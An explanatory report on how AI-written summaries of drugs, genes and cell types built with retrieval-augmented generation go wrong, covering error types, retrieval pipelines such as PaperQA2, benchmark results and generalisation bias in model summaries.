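# The reliability of AI-written summaries of drugs, diseases and cell types based on retrieved literature

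## What these summaries are and the ways they can be wrong

An AI-written topic summary is a short reference article on one drug, disease, gene or cell type. A search program finds publications on the topic, and a language model drafts the article from them and adds citations. Readers range from molecular biologists to people looking up an illness online.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. What it has learned about a drug is stored in its parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two problems this causes in medicine. First, LLMs often produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Second, the parameters stay fixed after training ends, so they don't include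 a treatment guideline published the following month.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The model writes from documents that a search has just found and placed in its input. Lewis and colleagues proposed the method in 2020 for answering general questions, according to *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), and its use in biomedicine came later. He and colleagues set out the basic machinery in four parts. There is a knowledge source K, which may hold journal articles, clinical guidelines and databases. A retriever R takes a query q and returns a set of documents D from K. A re-ranking step S sorts D by relevance to the query, giving an ordered list D′. The LLM, G, takes the query together with the top few documents on that list and writes the text g. Put together:

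g = G(q, S(q, R(q, K)))

A document that is missing from K, or that R fails to find, cannot reach the text through retrieval. The formula also doesn't confine G to the documents in D′. The model can still write a sentence from what it learned in training and put a citation next to it.

Suppose an editor wants a page on metformin, a common diabetes drug. The editor enters the name, and the program runs several searches, on uses, dose, side effects and kidney disease. It collects and ranks the articles, then passes the best to the LLM, which writes a draft with citations. Before the page goes online, a program may check the sentences against their sources, the model or a person may correct those that fail, and an expert may read the whole draft. The early steps can also repeat. *WikiCrow* (Rodriques, 2023) describes a system that searches again when it finds a paper that uses a different word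 for the same concept.

### Who makes them, and for whom

Groups such as the research organisation FutureHouse produce gene articles. FutureHouse's WikiCrow system writes them in the style of Wikipedia for biologists whose experiments leave them with lists of unfamiliar genes, such as MGAT5B and ADGRA3.

Cell type guides serve researchers who study tissue one cell at a time. The best known is CellGuide, part of the free data platform that Abdulla, Aevermann and colleagues built at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and partner institutions (*CZ CELLxGENE Discover*, 2024). An LLM writes CellGuide's longer cell descriptions, and experts review them. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the editors of the Cell Ontology, a standard catalogue of cell types that many other databases rely on, then adopt the descriptions that pass their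 own review.

Drug treatment synopses are short accounts of the evidence behind a therapy. On HemOnc.org, a free wiki on cancer drugs and blood disorders, specialists began writing them by hand in 2021. The site began a pilot with LLMs in 2023, with the page editors still in charge. The synopses are meant for learners, patients and caregivers as well as the health professionals who use the site's technical pages. Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, tested four commercial models on writing these synopses, with one plain request per treatment. They added no retrieval system of their own and name RAG as a possible improvement, so the mistakes they found are only indirect evidence of what a retrieval system would get wrong.

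Health summaries in search engines reach the most people. Google's AI Overviews appear above or among ordinary results, and Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* describes people using them for everything from common illnesses to rare conditions. The overviews use RAG over Google's own search index. Google tells website owners that the model runs related queries alongside the user's own and that the finished text links to supporting pages. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the overviews "can and will make mistakes". They are a borderline case for this report, because a search for "metformin" produces something close to a topic summary, while a search for "metformin before a CT scan" produces an answer to a specific question.

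### Supported is not the same as true

Checking a page means breaking it into claims, the smallest statements a reader can check on their own. The sentence "Metformin reduces glucose production in the liver and may lower vitamin B12 levels" contains two claims, and a source may support one without mentioning the other.

A claim is supported if the cited or retrieved source states or implies it, and unsupported otherwise. A supported claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date, and a true claim can be unsupported because its citation is irrelevant.

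Metformin is a good test case because it has a US label, the prescribing document that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets* (2025) gives the current rules. The tablets are for adults and children aged ten and over with type 2 diabetes, alongside diet and exercise. Patients must not take them if their eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is below 30 millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Starting treatment at an eGFR between 30 and 45 is not advisable.

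The kidney rule used to be based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. According to The Medical Letter (2016), a bulletin on drugs, the old limit ruled out women with a level of 1.4 mg/dL or more and men with 1.5 or more. A notice from the FDA (2016) replaced creatinine with eGFR and opened metformin to more patients. The copy of a metformin label at DrugCentral, an online drug database, has a warning that the drug may lower vitamin B12.

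Those facts are enough to give an example of each of the four combinations. Each table cell contains a sentence that might appear on a metformin page today, with the source the page cites for it.

| | The cited source supports the claim | The cited source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take metformin." Cited: the Cardinal Health label of 2025. | "Metformin may lower vitamin B12 levels." Cited: the FDA notice of 2016, which concerns kidney function and has nothing on the vitamin. |
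| **False** | "Women with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL or more must not take metformin." Cited: a US label from before April 2016. | "The US label covers children with type 2 diabetes from the age of six." Cited: the Cardinal Health label of 2025, where the age is ten. |

A pharmacist would not question the sentence on vitamin B12, because it is correct. A reader without that training who opens the citation finds no support for the sentence and cannot tell whether it was invented. The error in the creatinine sentence is harder to catch because the sentence agrees with its source. Comparing the two will not reveal it, so someone has to know or find out that a newer rule exists.

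"True" in the table means "in agreement with the current label", but the label has changed. The FDA acted on petitions from 2012 and 2013, and the safety studies it relied on date from 2002 to 2012. A page from 2014 that followed the label of the time exactly would have been supported and officially correct, but stricter than the published evidence warranted. Genes and cell types usually have no label, so an expert has to judge what is true from a literature that may itself be divided. Checking whether a page is supported requires only the page and its source.

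### Six kinds of error

A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a publication that does not exist. The two haematologists who reviewed the synopses for Rubinstein and colleagues found citations to nonexistent studies of cancer treatments. A reader without medical knowledge can catch this error by looking up the title.

A *wrong source* is a real publication that does not support the claim beside it. In a synopsis of a four-drug combination for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, GPT-4 cited a trial called GEM-CESAR, which did not test that combination or involve newly diagnosed patients. GPT-4 also left out PERSEUS, the trial that did test the combination in such patients. Because the cited publication is real, readers will notice the error only if they open the paper.

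A *contradiction* is a claim that conflicts with its source. For example, a metformin page might say the maximum daily dose for children is 2,550 mg and cite the label, but the label gives 2,000 mg for children and 2,550 mg for adults. Because 2,550 mg appears in the label, a quick search for the number would seem to confirm the claim.

It can be hard to tell whether a statement contradicts its source or merely lacks support. Llama wrote that in the ENDURANCE trial one myeloma combination showed "similar efficacy but improved tolerability" against another. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the trial did not show the combination to be superior in either respect. Llama's sentence lacks support if read as a claim about the drugs, but contradicts the source if read as a claim about the trial's findings.

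*Overgeneralisation* means stating a finding for more people, doses, species or conditions than the study covered. People make this error as well as models. Earlier versions of the Cell Ontology, a catalogue of animal cells, placed taste receptor cells in the tongue. Tan and colleagues explain that this was wrong because insects and other arthropods have such cells but no tongue. Cell type pages are especially prone to this error because they list marker genes, whose activity identifies a cell. For example, the gene Lhx1 identifies Cajal–Retzius neurons quite well within the mouse hippocampus but poorly across the whole mouse brain, so a page that lists it as a marker without giving the region overgeneralises.

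An *outdated statement* was once correct but no longer is, like the creatinine limit for metformin. Such errors can do harm without looking dangerous. The old limit is too cautious, so some patients with mildly or moderately weak kidneys who could take the drug do not get it.

A *harmful omission* leaves out something a reader needs to know to avoid harm. An example is a metformin summary that doesn't mention lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal build-up of acid in the blood, which has a boxed warning at the top of the Cardinal Health label. The early symptoms are often nonspecific, such as malaise, aching muscles, sleepiness or stomach pain, so a patient who hasn't read about the risk has little reason to connect them with a diabetes tablet. Reviewers of the myeloma synopses noted that Claude often played down or left out the evidence on toxicity.

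One sentence can contain two kinds of error at once. Rubinstein and colleagues imagine a synopsis that recommends four-drug treatment as standard for myeloma patients who cannot have a transplant, without adding that the trials excluded older and frailer people. This overgeneralises the trials' results and omits the warning that would have protected the patients most at risk.

The two-by-two table also doesn't cover harmful omissions, because it classifies only the sentences that are on the page. A page could be unsafe to rely on because of what it leaves out, even if every claim on it is true and supported.

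### Why a page is harder to get right than an answer

Much of the work on RAG in medicine concerns answering single questions. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) describes two such systems, Almanac and Clinfo.ai, which search the biomedical literature to answer a clinical question and give citations for the answer. Writing a reference page differs from this task in ways that affect reliability, so what holds for these systems may not hold for reference pages.

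The most obvious difference between a summary page and a single answer is that the page makes more claims. Suppose a page makes 40 claims and each has a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that the page has none is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. In practice errors probably cluster, since one bad source can affect several sentences. Clustering means that more pages have no errors and the rest have more, but the average is still 0.8 per page. At that rate a collection of 1,000 pages would contain about 800 errors, even though 98% accuracy sounds excellent for a single answer.

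A wrong sentence in a summary misleads everyone who looks up the topic, not just one person who asked a question. These readers also have different needs. A biologist may want to know how metformin acts on the liver, while a patient may want to know whether to stop taking it before a scan. Leaving out the advice about scans can be trivial for the biologist but dangerous for the patient.

A stored page can also become outdated, because it keeps what the search found on the day of writing until somebody revises it. If a system had written its metformin article in March 2016, the kidney section would have been out of date within weeks. A system that runs a new search for each question has a chance of finding the new rule. Gene and cell type pages can become outdated in the same way. The Cell Ontology used to class endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a type of epithelial cell. Its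 editors have since separated the two, so descriptions written under the old scheme need revising.

The hardest difference to deal with is that these summaries are written without a reader's question. A question shows what a complete answer has to contain, so a patient with kidney disease who asks whether metformin is safe will notice if the reply does not mention kidneys. The question also steers the search, since q in the formula then includes the words "kidney disease". When q is only the name of a drug, the program or its designers must choose which subtopics to look for, and any subtopic they leave out is never searched. Official labels avoid this problem with a fixed set of numbered sections, including dosage, contraindications and warnings, which makes a missing section easier to notice than a missing paragraph about kidneys in a prose summary of metformin.

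## Finding the evidence: how retrieval works and what it misses

A search that starts from the bare name of a drug or gene has to turn the name into queries, find papers, and cut them down to the few thousand words the model writes from. PaperQA2, FutureHouse's 2024 search system, which was also used for its later WikiCrow articles, is a useful example of these steps because its developers published the settings and tested the system with parts removed.

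### PaperQA2, step by step

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how PaperQA2 works. PaperQA2 is an agent, meaning an LLM that can run a set of programs, read their output and choose which to run next.

1. **Keyword search.** The LLM writes a query and sends it to services such as Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers. By default twelve candidates come back. PaperQA2 reads those it can get in full text and skips the rest.
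2. **Splitting.** A program cuts each paper into overlapping passages of roughly 9,000 characters.
3. **Ranking by similarity.** A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar matters get similar vectors. The question gets a vector too. For a question q and a passage p, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, q·p / (|q||p|), which is 1 when the two point the same way. The 30 closest passages go on to the next step.
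4. **Scoring and summarising.** An LLM reads each of the 30 passages next to the question, summarises whatever bears on it, and scores its relevance out of ten. The scores replace the similarity ranking.
5. **Following citations.** From every paper with a summary that scored eight or more, a program collects the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. It keeps those connected to at least a third of the starting papers, up to a limit of twelve, and their passages go through the same ranking and scoring.
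6. **Answering.** The best summaries, 15 by default, go into a final prompt. The LLM must cite only from them, and must reply that it cannot answer if they are not enough.

The agent can go back to an earlier step. In *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about one amino acid in mSandy2, a fluorescent protein. The agent's first query used nearly every technical term from the question and found a single paper. It then tried a broader query on the protein's structure, which added two more papers and four relevant passages.

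### How it compared with experts

The developers tested the system on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent biology papers. The question writers picked details that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Every question includes the option to answer that there is not enough information. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions a system chose to answer, and accuracy is the share among all questions.

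On LitQA2, PaperQA2 reached a precision of 85.2% and an accuracy of 66.0%. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science took the same test. They had about a week, received paid incentives and could use any online tool except AI. Their precision was 73.8% and their accuracy was 67.7%. The system got about as many questions right as the experts and fewer wrong, largely because it declined to answer 21.9% of them. Only the precision result supports the paper's claim of superhuman performance on LitQA2, since the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

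High precision is valuable on a reference page, where a wrong answer becomes a false sentence. But when a system declines to answer, it leaves a gap that readers may not notice. Each LitQA2 question also has a target paper. A page on metformin has to draw on many papers, so a system could do well on LitQA2 and still miss half the literature on the drug's side effects.

Skarlinski and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the part had no effect.

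| Change to PaperQA2 | Effect on LitQA2 |
|---|---|
| No LLM scoring and summarising of passages | Lower accuracy (p < 0.001) and lower precision |
| A fixed order of steps instead of an agent | Lower accuracy (p = 0.015), precision about the same |
| No citation following | Fewer target papers found (p = 0.022); accuracy lower, but this could be chance (p = 0.069) |
| LLM scores only 1 passage instead of 10 | Lower accuracy (p = 0.014) |
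| Different passage sizes or a better PDF reader | No significant effect |

The combined effect of the redesign is clearer than the effect of any single change. The original PaperQA used a weaker model for summarising, scored fewer passages and could not follow citations. The redesign raised accuracy by 29 points from 36.7% and precision by 9 points from 76.5%. When GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 did the summarising, accuracy was lower than with no summarising at all. Using a cheap model to filter passages may therefore discard the evidence before it reaches the better model.

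### What has succeeded it

By late 2026, PaperQA2 is used mostly for comparison. Several of its developers presented a successor in February under the company name Edison Scientific. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza et al., 2026) reports that the new system reads figures and tables as well as text, and improves accuracy by 15% to 45% over PaperQA2. It also drops much of the old framework. The LLM opens documents and decides when it has enough evidence, because newer models can handle long chains of tool use without a fixed routine.

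*LABBench2* (2026) includes LitQA3, a successor to LitQA2 with 168 questions of the same kind. LitQA2 remains in use, for instance in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), where access to PaperQA2 sharply raised the scores of the models tested. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) trained agents to search, using reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and reward) on 16 million biomedical abstracts. These agents beat retrieval systems without that training.

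Better models still need to search the literature. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) tested systems on 91 LitQA2 questions with the answer options removed, which made guessing much harder. GPT-5.4 got 17.6% right from memory. OpenScholar, an open-source system for literature reviews, got 34.1% of all the questions right, and only 40.3% of those it answered. Yet Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) describes OpenScholar's citations as about as accurate as those of human experts. A system can evidently cite accurately and still fail to find a detail that appears in a single paper.

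### Papers the search does not find

Many systems search only abstracts, which are easier to obtain than full papers. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this limits retrieval. The curators of dictyBase, a database on the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*, write short statements about each gene and cite a paper for them. The study turned these statements into 1,656 queries and tested whether a search found the cited paper.

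An LLM sorted 1,857 pairs of statement and paper by how much of the evidence the abstract contained. In 387 of them (21%), the abstract did not contain enough. The researchers had full texts for most of these. When they searched only abstracts, the right paper was among the first 1,000 candidates 78% of the time. Adding the full text raised this to 97%.

The order of the results also matters, because a model that will read 15 passages gains little from a paper that is merely somewhere among 1,000 candidates. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores across queries. A query scores 1 if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third and so on, and here it scores nothing below tenth place. For statements where the cited paper's abstract lacked the details, full text raised the average from 0.16 to 0.39. Where the abstract already contained them,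 the average with full text was 0.84. Full text brings the missing paper into the pool but often leaves it too far down the list. The improvement for a single query can still be large. One statement said that amoebae without a working *gefE* gene are less sensitive to a signalling molecule called DIF. The cited paper ranked 54th on its abstract, which does not mention this, and first on its full text.

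A search can also miss a paper that uses a different name for the same thing. A query about the gene DetA ranked the right paper 39th because the paper uses the name DET1. When Wang and colleagues added the synonym from dictyBase, the paper moved to first. The same problem arises for drug pages, with brand names and with the code names that companies use before a drug has a proper name. Ranking models can make good search results worse. For a statement about where the protein DymA sits in the cell, keyword matching ranked the right paper second, but a small general-purpose ranking model then moved it to 60th, below papers that matched the parts of the cell but not the protein. Two better-suited ranking models, one trained on PubMed searches and one much larger, did improve on keyword matching overall.

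Readers cannot tell from a finished text how much the search missed, even if they check every reference. TREC BioGen is a yearly public test, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which systems answer health questions and cite PubMed articles. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2025 round. Among the fully judged entries, the one that found the most relevant articles had references that were nearly all relevant (95%), but they made up only 14% of the relevant articles that the entries had found between them. Part of the shortfall comes from the rules, which limited each answer to 250 words and each sentence to three references.

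### When retrieved text distracts

Giving the model more text can make its answers less accurate. Skarlinski and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the final step received five summaries, while precision was highest with fifteen. They had expected more summaries to raise accuracy, by making it more likely that the key passage was included, and to lower precision, by adding distractions. Perhaps a model with more to compare is more careful about answering, but the reason isn't clear from the experiment.

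Deka and Singh (2026) tested retrieval more directly in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*. They asked models to decide whether the evidence supports, contradicts or does not address each of 1,752 health claims from five existing collections. They searched PubMed once per claim and stored the abstracts, so every model that used retrieval saw the same ones. In the central comparison, models judged the claims with no evidence, with the retrieved abstracts, and with the reference evidence that came with each collection.

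The score is macro-F1. For each of the three verdicts, F1 combines precision P and recall R (the share of cases with that verdict that a system finds) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

Nine classifiers, small language models trained only to pick a verdict, scored 0.547 when given the claim alone. Their score fell to 0.386 with retrieved abstracts and rose to 0.692 with the reference evidence. Three LLMs that gave only a verdict scored 0.331 on the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence. So the models could use good evidence, but the search rarely found it. When the original source article was known, it appeared in the top ten results only 22% of the time. For the three classifiers that Deka and Singh examined most closely, retrieved text changed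 correct verdicts to wrong ones at a rate of about 28% and wrong verdicts to correct ones at a rate of 14% to 16%.

They also measured how much of the possible benefit the search delivered. Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct verdict, with the claim alone (C), with retrieved text (R) or with the reference evidence (G):

recovery = (p_R − p_C) / (p_G − p_C)

Suppose the probability is 0.40 with the claim alone and 0.90 with the reference evidence. If retrieved text raises it to 0.65, recovery is 0.5, or half the benefit of the reference evidence. If retrieved text lowers it to 0.15, recovery is −0.5. The average includes only claims where the reference evidence helps, and each value stays between −1 and 1.

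| Collection | Recovery (classifiers) | LLM score, claim alone | LLM score, with PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 0.44 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | −0.03 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | −0.22 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | −0.38 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

The claims in PubMedQA and SciFact are mostly about research findings, which is what PubMed contains. PUBHEALTH includes news stories and misinformation, and checking those may require a guideline or a press report. It also supplies 974 of the 1,752 claims, so it strongly affects the overall result. HealthFC is harder to explain, since retrieval hurt the classifiers but helped the LLMs, though it has only 73 claims in the test.

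The 28% shouldn't be taken at face value, because some of the correct verdicts that retrieval made wrong were guesses. A classifier that sees only the claim has no evidence, so it must be relying on luck or on learned patterns in the wording. About a third of the test claims also shared their evidence text with other parts of the dataset, though the main pattern held when Deka and Singh removed those claims.

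Most sentences in a topic summary resemble the research claims, where retrieval helped a lot. The exceptions would be the practical parts of a drug page, such as public health advice. An abstract on a related subject is most dangerous there, because the model can use its vocabulary to write a plausible sentence and cite it as a respectable source, even though the abstract doesn't address the claim. A later section discusses one way to reduce this risk, which is to limit the search to curated sources.

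### Finding articles that disagree

"Metformin lowers vitamin B12" and "Metformin does not lower vitamin B12" share nearly every word and are about the same thing, so a similarity search will tend to place them close together even though they contradict each other. To report a dispute, a summary has to draw on both kinds of paper and distinguish between them.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, had trouble finding abstracts that contradict a claim while preparing an entry for TREC BioGen. They practised on 188 claims from SciFact, 64 of which had a contradicting abstract, and scored each search by the reciprocal rank of that abstract. Keyword search followed by a classifier scored 0.109. Their most elaborate method, a similarity search on 25 negated rewrites of each claim using phrases such as "no effect of", scored only 0.023.

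Retrieval worked once a crude filter removed every sentence that lacked one of 23 negating phrases, such as "no evidence of". Keyword search with this filter scored 0.750. Sahoo and colleagues blame similarity search for the earlier failures, but similarity search with the same filter scored 0.766, so the filter seems to have mattered more than the type of search. They chose keyword search partly because a vector index of all PubMed would need too much memory and computing power. The filter can miss contradictions that don't involve a negating phrase, such as when one study finds that a drug raises a risk and another finds that it lowers it.

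Results on the full literature were much worse. In one 2025 BioGen task, systems received 40 health questions with 194 answer sentences, each with supporting articles. For each sentence, they had to search 26.8 million PubMed abstracts for up to three new supporting articles and up to three contradicting ones. Experts judged one entry per team on ten of the questions, reading 244 abstracts in all.

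The best precision for contradicting articles was 8.33%, so about eleven of every twelve articles offered as contradictions were not judged to be contradictions. The best recall was 10%, on a lenient measure that gives full credit for a sentence if the system finds at least one contradicting article. Both figures came from a simple baseline system built by the organisers, Gupta and colleagues. Three of the eight judged entries found no contradicting articles. The best precision for supporting articles was 68%, counting partial support. An automatic judge scored every entry on all the questions, and the best F1 scores it gave were 15.67 out of 100 for contradictions and 67.74 for support.

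These numbers probably understate the systems' performance somewhat. The sentences come from answers that experts had already curated, and some, such as the statement that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis, may have no published evidence against them. When no contradicting article exists, every article a system offers as a contradiction counts as an error. Ten questions is also a small sample. But the gap between the results for support and contradiction is too wide for either problem to account for it.

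PaperQA2's developers had better results with ContraCrow, which takes a claim from a paper and searches the literature for evidence against it. In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, it flagged an average of 2.34 claims per paper as contradicted, and experts who could see its reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample. When experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing the reasoning, they agreed with ContraCrow 60% of the time and with each other 76% of the time.

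It also misses many false statements. Skarlinski and colleagues tested it on statements made from LitQA2 questions, half of them deliberately false. It judged about 73% of the statements correctly and wrongly flagged only 7% of the true ones, which means it caught only about 53% of the false ones.

One of the contradictions it did find concerns LEF1, a gene active in some colorectal cancers. A 2010 study linked high levels of the LEF1 protein to longer survival, and a 2011 study linked them to shorter survival. If the search for a gene page found only the first paper, the page would state the link to longer survival as a fact and cite a real paper that supports it. A generated page that mentions no dispute is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. To include disputes, a builder has to run a separate search for opposing evidence and have someone read the results, because most of them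 will be irrelevant.

Scoring can even reward one-sided pages. BioGen penalises answers whose citations contradict their sentences, which is a sensible check on sloppy citing. Sahoo and colleagues' system got a perfect score of zero such citations from the automatic judge on the answer-writing task. However, its model had received only articles retrieved as support, because the team had run out of time to add their contradiction search.

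### Retracted papers and weak studies

A retrieved paper can be relevant to the query and still be wrong. A journal can retract an article for an honest error or for fraud, but the old text stays in databases and downloaded copies. Retraction doesn't change the wording, so a similarity search ranks the article as highly as before. The search doesn't check accuracy, so it would also retrieve made-up papers about an invented disease.

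Retractions are recorded, so a program can look them up. White and colleagues say that PaperQA3 checks for retractions and for predatory journals, which charge fees and publish papers with little or no real review. The system passes this information to the LLM to counter its tendency to treat every source as reliable. Their accuracy figures are for the whole system and don't measure how often the LLM acts on these warnings.

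No register lists studies that are merely weak. PaperQA2 gave its LLM each paper's journal and citation count, which are poor measures of quality. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out that prominent papers can have serious flaws and careful work in small journals gets overlooked. Its system has an LLM audit each paper against eleven checks drawn from standard reporting guidelines for medical research. The checks include whether the sample was large enough, how the researchers handled missing data, and whether an observational study adjusted for other possible causes.

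A paper's quality is the share of applicable checks it passes, with half a mark where the audit is unsure. The system multiplies this by a factor that shrinks when the text repeats evidence it already has. A study that passes eight of ten checks but is half repetition contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It then adds up these contributions for the supporting papers (H_S), the refuting ones (H_R) and the neutral ones (H_N):

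log-odds = log[(H_S + λ) / (H_R + λ)] − α log(1 + H_N)

The constants λ and α come from tuning on other claims. λ keeps the ratio finite when one side has no papers, and α sets how much neutral papers count against the claim. The system converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 and accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold, which varies with the kind of claim and the amount of evidence.

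Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 claims, most of them from retracted papers, using four sets of evidence that ran from the first findings to a later consensus. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, which was 10 to 14 points above the next best method on each set. But the test had about 20 invalid claims for every valid one, so a program that rejected everything would score about 0.49. VERIRAG's lowest score is only slightly above that baseline, and most of the other methods' scores are below it. The researchers also used prompts to build imitations of the other methods, and only two other LLMs checked the audit's judgements.

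The audit can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. For example, several rival methods accepted a retracted paper's claim that levels of certain growth factors were raised in the lungs of rats with high blood pressure. VERIRAG rejected the claim because the paper had no sample size calculation, no account of missing data and no check for outliers. Many sound laboratory papers also leave these out, so such a strict audit could reject good evidence too.

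In another case, VERIRAG accepted a retracted paper's claim that low oxygen causes inflammation in "all" types of arterial plaque. The paper's own figure showed no significant effect in early plaques, but VERIRAG reads only text and relied on the written description. A system that can read figures might have caught the discrepancy.

Benchmarks are beginning to test whether AI systems can judge if a study is fit for a particular purpose. *LABBench2* has a task built from 100 systematic reviews, with questions about studies that expert panels had ruled out as evidence. The program also has to keep rechecking a stored page's references for as long as the page stays online, because a journal may retract a paper years after the page cited it.

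## Writing the draft: how text departs from its sources

A draft can depart from its sources even when the search has found the right papers and the prompt contains the right passages. The retrieved passages make the model more likely to use their wording, but the facts and phrasing it learned in training also influence what it writes. Ordinary text generation doesn't check the finished sentence against the passage it came from.

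### Additions, deletions and mix-ups

The simplest way a summary departs from its sources is by adding facts they don't contain. A trial report may give a drug's results without explaining how the drug works. A summary for general readers seems to need that explanation, so the model writes one from memory. Fang, Dai and Karimi (2024), in *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, had seven models write plain-language summaries of 25 biomedical articles, and two doctors checked the 1,445 sentences. Depending on the model, 3% to 17% of sentences had no support in the article. Many of these were true, and fewer than 5% of any model's sentences were both unsupported and false. Summaries that reworded the article more freely tended to contain more outside facts. A correct explanation from memory does little harm in a summary without references,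 but on a reference page it ends up beside a citation to a paper that doesn't contain it.

Deletions are harder to notice, because a sentence in a trial report usually gives the dose, duration, participants and comparison treatment, and a writer can cut any of these and still have a grammatical sentence. If a writer cuts "in mice", the result reads as a result about people. None of the studies discussed here counts that mistake separately. The nearest evidence comes from *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), which tested seven models on extracting calcium-binding measurements from research articles. The best three got the measured value right about 97% of the time, but were less reliable at identifying the biological preparation and experimental conditions it belonged to. Their accuracy over everything they had to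 extract was 92.6%.

A summary can turn an association into a causal claim by changing the verb. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give an example from a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Women who exercise and don't smoke may also differ from other women in other ways that affect their risk, so the association could exist even if these habits didn't lower it.

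Models can also attribute a fact about one thing to something similar. Liraglutide, exenatide and dulaglutide are related diabetes drugs, all approved for young people. According to *Pediatric diabetes update*, patients take liraglutide once a day and the other two once a week. If a prompt contains passages on all three, the model can attach the daily schedule to the wrong drug, and the sentence will look ordinary.

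### One trial in three drafts

A trial of dulaglutide shows how small edits add up. It enrolled 154 people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes and gave them weekly injections of 0.75 mg, 1.5 mg or a placebo for 26 weeks. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* reports that HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, fell by 0.6 percentage points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher. HbA1c was below the 7% target in 51% of those on the drug and 14% of those on the placebo. The drug had no effect on body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.

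| Draft | Sentence | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In a 26-week trial of 154 people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide lowered blood sugar more than a placebo did, but had no effect on BMI." | The doses are missing, and so is the fact that participants could also be taking metformin or insulin. |
| 2 | "Weekly dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes." | The trial has disappeared, along with its size, its length, the placebo and the result on BMI. |
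| 3 | "Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes." | The sentence now includes a verdict on safety and covers treatment in general. |

An editor trying to save space might make either change without much thought. In one summary that Peters and Chin-Yee collected, the model Llama 3.3 produced something very close to the third draft directly from the trial's abstract.

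The word "safe" departs furthest from the source. A similar proportion of patients had side effects on dulaglutide and on placebo, though nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea were more common on dulaglutide. But if about 100 of the 154 participants took the drug, a harm that affects one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the trial (0.99^100). The draft's omission of the BMI result also matters, because dulaglutide belongs to the same family as several well-known weight-loss drugs, and readers may assume that it also reduces weight in teenagers.

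The FDA has approved dulaglutide for patients aged ten and over with type 2 diabetes, so a doctor might well accept the third draft as true. The draft is still unsupported if the page cites only this trial.

### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarize 200 abstracts from leading medical and multidisciplinary journals, and had some of the models also summarize 100 full medical articles, which produced 4,900 summaries in total. Two of the researchers recorded whether each text's conclusions described a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action where the original only described a result. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these. A third person, who did not know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

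The table shows the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that had a broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary, and the accuracy prompt added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
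| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

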